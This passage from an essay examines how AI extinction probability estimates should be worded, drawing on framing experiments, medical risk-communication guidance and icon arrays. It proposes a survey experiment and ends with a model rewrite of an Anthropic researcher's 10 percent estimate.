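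It is hard to say how much of this came from the arguments. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given higher numbers because the speaker had just asked them to worry. The audience was also unusual. Its median before the talk was already ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023, although some of that difference may come from the form of the question. Kestin and Soares had people choose from seven ranges instead of naming their own number. Two of the ranges covered everything up to 20 percent, and the middle one was 40 to 60 percent. Someone with no firm opinion may take the middle range as the normal answer.

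Kestin and Soares used the same mortality-frame question both times, and an hour of argument moved this audience's estimates by six points. In the American life-expectancy studies, asking about living instead of dying changed estimates by more than 20 points. The two numbers come from very different topics and people, so they don't show that wording has more effect than argument. It would still be worth knowing how the Harvard audience would have answered a question about survival.

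### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read the same AI extinction estimate as either a chance of death or a chance of survival. One of the closest designs is in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which participants answered questions about AI before and after reading one of several packets of articles. Most packets varied the kind of AI system and whether the text described it in human terms. Another, the "Doomsday" packet, compared the power of AI with that of nuclear weapons. A researcher could use the same procedure to test the two wordings by replacing each packet with a single sentence.

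A useful version would have five groups, all reading about an estimate by the same unnamed AI researcher:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Mortality frame | There is a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans by the end of 2036 |
| Survival frame, with "not" | There is a 90 percent chance that AI does not kill all humans by the end of 2036 |
| Survival frame, without "not" | There is a 90 percent chance that humanity survives AI until the end of 2036 |
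| Two-sided | There is a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans by the end of 2036 and a 90 percent chance that it does not |
| No number | Researchers disagree about whether AI could kill all humans by the end of 2036 |

The sentences use exactly 10 percent because a bound changes direction between the frames. "More than 10 percent" for death becomes "less than 90 percent" for survival, and people might misread one more often than the other. The sentences give a year because "the next decade" is ambiguous. There are two survival versions because the word "not" may make a forecast sound like one side of an argument, as climate experiments by Juanchich and colleagues suggest. The group given no number provides a baseline for testing whether either frame changes people's views.

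The main outcome should be a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the participant would support a law that halts the training of more powerful AI until an independent body has approved it. Participants should also rate how likely the disaster seems and how worried they are. Two further questions would help to explain any difference. Participants would say how worried the researcher who made the estimate seems, which tests for information leakage, and what could happen in the other 90 percent of cases, which shows how many people think those cases mean a good future.

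The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For two groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ say yes, the standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If 50 percent would support the law in one frame and 60 percent in the other, each group needs about 385 people. If the difference is between 50 and 55 percent, each group needs about 1,560.

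The larger figure, 1,560 people per group, is more sensible. A shift from 50 to 60 percent is about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the effect that Freeman and colleagues found on worry about COVID-19, and support for a law should move less than worry does. Five groups of 1,560 make 7,800 people, a large survey but one that a government or big foundation could afford. With less money, researchers could keep only the mortality frame and the survival frame without "not", which would take about 3,120 people. A sample the size of Trippenbach and colleagues' would be too small, because 1,063 people split into two groups would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 8.5 points or more.

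A more ambitious version would tell half of each group that a computer had picked the wording at random. This would separate information leakage from the effect of the words by testing whether the gap between the frames is smaller in that half. Even if the gap disappeared there completely, showing this would take about four times as many people in each group as detecting the gap itself, or roughly 6,200 instead of 1,560 for a gap of 5 points.

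Many people have now heard the number in the mortality frame, which will complicate any such test. A participant who reads "a 90 percent chance that humanity survives" may recognize it as the 10 percent estimate reworded. That would make the effect smaller than it would have been in August 2026. Researchers should ask participants at the end whether they had heard the estimate before, and report the results for those who had not.

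An experiment on the experts would be cheaper, because AI Impacts already uses several versions of its extinction question. It could add one that asks for the probability that humanity avoids both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and give it to a random half of the respondents. If the wording made no difference, the average answers to the old and new questions would add up to 100 percent. In the life-expectancy surveys, the equivalent sums ran from 103 to 125. If the researchers' answers added up to 110, the risk implied by the survival question would be 10 points lower, and a mean of 18 percent would become 8.

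## How to present the number

Until someone runs that experiment, anyone stating or reporting a p(doom) has to borrow advice from medicine, where the standard advice is to give both frames. Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, imagined a patient considering dangerous heart surgery, whose doctor can say that five years after surgery, 90 percent of patients are alive and 10 percent are dead.

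Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, also advise giving both the chance of survival and the chance of death, and credit the advice to Gigerenzer and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. In their model sentence, a doctor expects 98 percent of people to survive a treatment, "which means" that 2 percent will die. Giving both figures spares readers a subtraction, and many need the help. AlphaGalileo, a science news service, reports a study in which only 34 percent of 4,637 American adults could pick out the largest number in an unordered list.

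Writers of patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments, work from similar rules. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists an international standards group's criteria, which include using both positive and negative frames, "e.g. showing both survival and death rates". *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, a 2021 update for the same group by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, recommends showing survival and mortality graphs together when a risk changes over time. It also recommends naming the people a risk applies to, stating the period it covers, keeping the same denominator throughout and doing the arithmetic for the reader.

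Bonner and colleagues did not review the research systematically and relied partly on their own expertise, so some of these rules are better tested than others. Writers don't always follow them. In *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension*, three of the five aids got the lowest possible mark on whether they offered more than one way of viewing the probabilities.

### Are two-sided statements neutral?

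Gigerenzer also wrote that framing effects "tend to disappear" when people have full information. The three studies he cites tested choices like the disease problem, where stating the missing half of an option often removes the effect. For a single rate, the claim is almost true by definition, because if everyone reads the same two-sided statement, there are no groups with different wordings to compare.

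Giving both the chance of survival and the chance of death is useful because the speaker can't steer people by picking one. But people who read both numbers might answer like those who read only about survival, like those who read only about death, or somewhere in between.

O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues (1985), in *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*, asked 208 visitors to an open house at the Ontario Cancer Institute and 216 nursing students to choose between drug treatments. They described the outcomes as chances of surviving, chances of dying or both. Most of the bias depended on whether the word "survive" appeared, which suggests that people who read both chances answered much like those who read only about survival. The framing effect was also in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted, so even specialists can misjudge which way a wording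 will influence people.

Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) tested graphs instead of sentences in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*. They randomly assigned people to see survival curves, mortality curves or both. People who saw only mortality curves were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than the other two groups.

*Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2013) gives the most detailed figures. It reuses the cancer problem from Peng's other 2013 experiment, in which surgery is more dangerous at first but leaves more patients alive after five years. The participants were 404 first-year medical students in China. Some imagined having cancer, and others imagined advising a patient. They answered on a scale from 1 (certain to choose radiation) to 6 (certain to choose surgery).

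| Who the decision was for | Read how many live | Read both | Read how many die |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| A patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

Students who read both numbers leaned toward surgery significantly more than those who read only about deaths, and did not differ significantly from those who read only about survivors. Among the students advising a patient, those who read both averaged 3.03, while the midpoint between the survival-only and deaths-only averages was about 2.79. With about 70 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Giving both numbers may therefore have the same effect as giving only the survival number, or an effect midway between the two frames.

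The two-sided version may have favored survival. For both treatments, it began with the patients who survive treatment and ended with those who "remain alive". It also said that everyone lives through radiation, but not that nobody dies during it. The experiment doesn't seem to have included a version that put the deaths first. O'Connor and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully fit here, because the version about deaths mentioned "survivors" and still pushed students toward radiation.

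In the Geneva survey, by contrast, people given full information answered like those who read only about deaths. But they had also read that the new drug cut deaths by a third, which could have raised their ratings.

Giving both numbers may leave people about as favorable to the bolder treatment as the frame that makes it look better. In Geneva, the mortality frame made the new drug look better, and people with full information responded like those who saw that frame. In the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, the survival frame made surgery look better, and people with full information responded more like the survival group than the mortality group. If so, stating p(doom) both ways would reassure people nearly as much as "a 90 percent chance that humanity survives". This is a guess from three studies, none of them about AI.

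Peng and colleagues also found that the wording mattered more to students who were advising someone else. The gap between the survival and mortality frames was 1.25 points for those students. For students deciding for themselves it was only 0.36, which was not significant. The paper is inconsistent about whether the difference between these two gaps is reliable, but a rough calculation from the averages suggests that chance would produce one this large only about one time in 90. Legislators and officials also decide for other people, so the wording of a p(doom) may affect them most.

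No trial seems to have tested whether the order of the two numbers in an AI forecast matters. The five-group experiment could easily test this by adding a sixth group that reads the two-sided sentence with survival first. Until someone runs that test, speakers have to choose an order without evidence.

### Icon arrays

A picture can show the chances of death and survival without putting one first. An icon array is a grid of symbols, often 100 or 1,000, that stand for the people at risk. For an operation that kills 10 percent of patients, it might have 100 figures, 10 of them dark. A reader sees the dead and the living at once and can judge the proportion without arithmetic.

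Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2010), in *How to Reduce the Effect of Framing on Messages About Health*, tested whether visual displays could counter framing. They described the risks of surgery to people with high and low numeracy as either a chance of surviving or a chance of dying, with or without a display such as an icon array or a bar chart. The wording affected how risky people thought the surgery was, and the displays reduced or removed this effect. A related study of sexually active young adults found that displays also helped with messages about sexually transmitted diseases.

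Icon arrays may be most helpful to people who find numbers difficult. In *Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks*, Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer (2009) tested them on 59 adults aged 62 to 77 and 112 students. Schneider and colleagues cite this work as evidence that icon arrays improve understanding, especially among less numerate people.

However, not every study has found that icon arrays work better than numbers, and few have tested whether they lead to better decisions. In one experiment, people imagined a very ill newborn and were too optimistic about its chances of survival. Showing them the true rate in an icon array didn't change this, and their gut feeling predicted which treatment they chose. People who badly want AI to go well, or who are sure that it won't, may be just as hard to persuade.

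The design of an array can also matter, though the evidence is mixed. *Icon Arrays für die medizinische Risikokommunikation* tested figures of people against smiley faces, and black and white against red and yellow, and found no effect on how people perceived or remembered a heart risk. In another experiment, people rated a treatment as slightly more effective when the colors clashed with convention, such as red for benefits. In *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects*, participants scrolled through a million dots to find the single red one. The array made them less worried, so a picture can influence people even when it shows both outcomes.

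In an array for p(doom), each symbol should stand for one possible future, perhaps as a small globe, rather than one person. If 10 of 100 human figures are dark, most readers will think that AI kills a tenth of humanity, when the forecast is a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone. A grid of futures could also show more than two outcomes. For the invented forecaster in the last section, it would have 12 globes where everyone dies, 55 where life is as good as today or better, and 33 in other colors for the outcomes in between. Nobody seems to have tested such a picture, and some readers might take the globes for a record of real events.

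### Should the speaker inform or persuade?

Schneider and colleagues, drawing on a 2020 article by Blastland and colleagues, distinguish persuasion, which succeeds when people change their behavior, from evidence communication, which succeeds when people understand the evidence well enough to decide for themselves. Evidence communication requires a balanced account of harms and benefits, openness about uncertainty and the quality of the evidence, and an effort to prevent misunderstandings.

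They suggest asking whether the audience has time to consider the evidence, whether it has consented to persuasion, and whether the speaker has a duty to inform, as a doctor does. For p(doom), the answers mostly favor informing. A forecast about the next ten years leaves time to consider the evidence, unlike an earthquake alarm, and people who come across a number in their news feed haven't agreed to be persuaded. These readers would also bear the risk. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, which is a good reason to give them information they can use.

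Some might object that a person who believes everyone might die should not be neutral. Schneider and colleagues allow that persuasion may be defensible in some emergencies, such as ordering an evacuation before a natural disaster. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) also point out, in a review of framing research, that perfect neutrality may be impossible because a speaker always has to choose what to mention and how.

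Researchers who are alarmed by a forecast may argue for a policy, but their alarm doesn't justify hiding half of the forecast. They can give both the chance of survival and the chance of death, and then say, "I think this risk is unacceptable, and we should stop." That way, listeners can tell the estimate from the opinion, and they don't have to infer the opinion from the wording.

Other people would state the chance of catastrophe first. The best argument for this is that governments have to make decisions about extinction. People already expect humanity to survive, so "a 90 percent chance of survival" gives them nothing to act on.

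According to Schneider and colleagues, people in L'Aquila, Italy, heard before the 2009 earthquake only that the absolute risk was low, although it was about 100 to 1,000 times the normal risk for the region. Hearing that humanity will probably survive could mislead people in the same way, because a low chance of disaster can be reassuring and still be a reason to act.

Critics of this approach worry about the effects of fear. Schneider and colleagues warn that emotional messages can cause numbness and fatigue, as they may have done with climate change. Véliz thinks fear can paralyze people or make them willing to give more power to those who promise safety, which would be perverse if those promising it were the companies building AI.

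These are reasons for care, but they don't show that a mortality frame backfires, and no experiment mentioned here has tested that for AI. A better reply is that extinction is only part of what governments have to decide about. A patient told only that surgery kills 10 percent can't choose sensibly. She also needs to know what it might cure and, as Gigerenzer says of his heart patient, her chance of survival without it. Similarly, anyone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what AI might achieve and how dangerous the world would be without it. A speaker can still lead with the catastrophe, as long as they go on to give the rest.

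### The case for giving no number

Several critics think nobody should put a probability on AI catastrophe. Gold (2026), a software engineer who works on AI infrastructure, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when the public hears "10 percent" from a head of alignment research, it assumes the figure is an expert estimate. During the pandemic, epidemiologists could study populations, earlier outbreaks and well-understood biology, but nobody has ever observed AI cause an extinction. Gold doesn't object to warning people, only to numbers that "don't come from actual data, a model, or observations".

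The economist Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, built on the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock held experts to account by making them state exactly what would happen and by when, then waiting to see who was right. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. Harford also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had called 10 percent reasonable but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

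Harford also objects that even a correct number can distract from the useful question. He describes planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want mainframes. Similarly, a government with a perfect p(doom) still wouldn't know which kinds of AI were dangerous or what to do about them.

Véliz points to disagreement among forecasters. In 2023, nine expert forecasters put the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent, while another group put the chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of this century at 2.1 percent. She concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless".

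Part of that gap comes from the dates. If the risk were the same every year, a 30.5 percent chance by 2200 would be about 15 percent by 2100. That is still seven times the other group's figure, even though that group was forecasting a less extreme disaster, so Véliz is right that the forecasters strongly disagree. But she also thinks the lower estimates are "probably closer to an accurate prediction", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that we can learn little about the world from the numbers, since she couldn't prefer one of them unless it was informative.

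The main weakness of this position is that words without numbers are often worse. Schneider and colleagues report that terms like "very likely" mean different things to different people, and that people overestimated the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines when they read only standard labels such as "common" or "very rare". Gold is willing to say that AI poses serious risks, but one reader may take "serious" to mean one chance in a thousand and another, one in two. Those readers would want very different policies, and neither would know what Gold believed.

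The critics are right that a catastrophe probability has less evidence behind it than a medical one. Bonner and colleagues note that even in medicine, a probability for one person is a subjective expression of confidence, because that person will either live or die. But a doctor can base it on many similar patients. Bonner and colleagues also think it is unclear whether numbers are always the best way to introduce a risk. The best response is to give the number together with the reason to doubt it.

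Harford describes a project that partly answers his own point. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Tetlock is involved in, AI systems forecast a range of AI disasters, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. We can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and a good record on those would be some reason to trust the forecasts of larger ones.

These AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 percent, so at least 3.5 points must come from other dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics. Gigerenzer's patient needs this kind of comparison, but the risk from other dangers is not the same as the risk in a world without AI, since AI might make those dangers better or worse.

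### Rewriting "a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone"

The following version of Evan Hubinger's estimate tries to meet the reasonable demands of all three positions:

> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills every human being by September 2036, which means a less than 90 percent chance that it does not. This is his personal judgment about future AI systems, not a measured rate or Anthropic's official estimate, and he attached no condition to it, such as weak safety laws. If AI does not kill everyone, it could still kill many people or take permanent control, or it could leave us as well off as today or better. He gave no probabilities for these outcomes. Other experts' estimates vary widely. In a survey from December 2024, about half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance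 that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In an earlier study, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

The evidence for each part varies a great deal:

| Part of the rewrite | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A number instead of "a serious risk" | Experiments, mostly on medical risks |
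| Both the chance of death and its complement | Experiments on treatments, which show that adding survival changes answers but not that the result is neutral |
| A deadline | Professional guidance, and evidence that risks look bigger over longer periods |
| The exact event | Professional guidance on saying what a risk refers to, plus judgment |
| Whose estimate it is, and the lack of a condition | Judgment, based on how the press changed the claim |
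| The outcomes besides extinction | Judgment |
| Other experts' estimates | Judgment, with indirect support from interviews about COVID-19 |
| The order of the two numbers | Judgment |

In interviews held while the Cambridge group was designing its COVID-19 calculator, people wanted to compare their risk of dying from the disease with other people's risk of dying from it, not with unrelated dangers. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest making comparisons within the same risk. For p(doom), that favors quoting other forecasters' estimates over the comparison with an aircraft, though applying a finding about COVID-19 to p(doom) is a large extrapolation.

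Other estimates can also bias readers, who tend to judge a number against the one they have just seen. For example, 0.38 percent may look tiny after 10 percent. Using the same denominator for both (100 in 1,000 and about 4 in 1,000) makes them easier to compare, but the first number still influences how readers judge the second.

The rewrite also can't remove the slant that "more than" adds. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a crowd of 150, which a speaker can truthfully describe as "more than 100" or "fewer than 200". Either choice suggests what the speaker thinks of its size. Someone who put the risk at 15 percent could likewise say "more than 10 percent" or "less than 20 percent". Only the forecaster can solve this, by giving a best guess or a range. Most research suggests that numerical ranges don't reduce trust, though Bonner and colleagues advise caution because people can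 find them hard to understand.

The rewrite is about 180 words, far too long for a headline. A one-sentence version could be "An Anthropic researcher thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, but many experts put the risk much lower." This leaves out the chance of survival, although experiments support including it more strongly than they support mentioning the researcher. The chance of survival is the first thing to cut because readers still get the researcher's actual forecast without it, and adding it would probably change the average reader's sense of danger only slightly. If the headline left out the deadline or the researcher, readers could get a forecast that nobody made.
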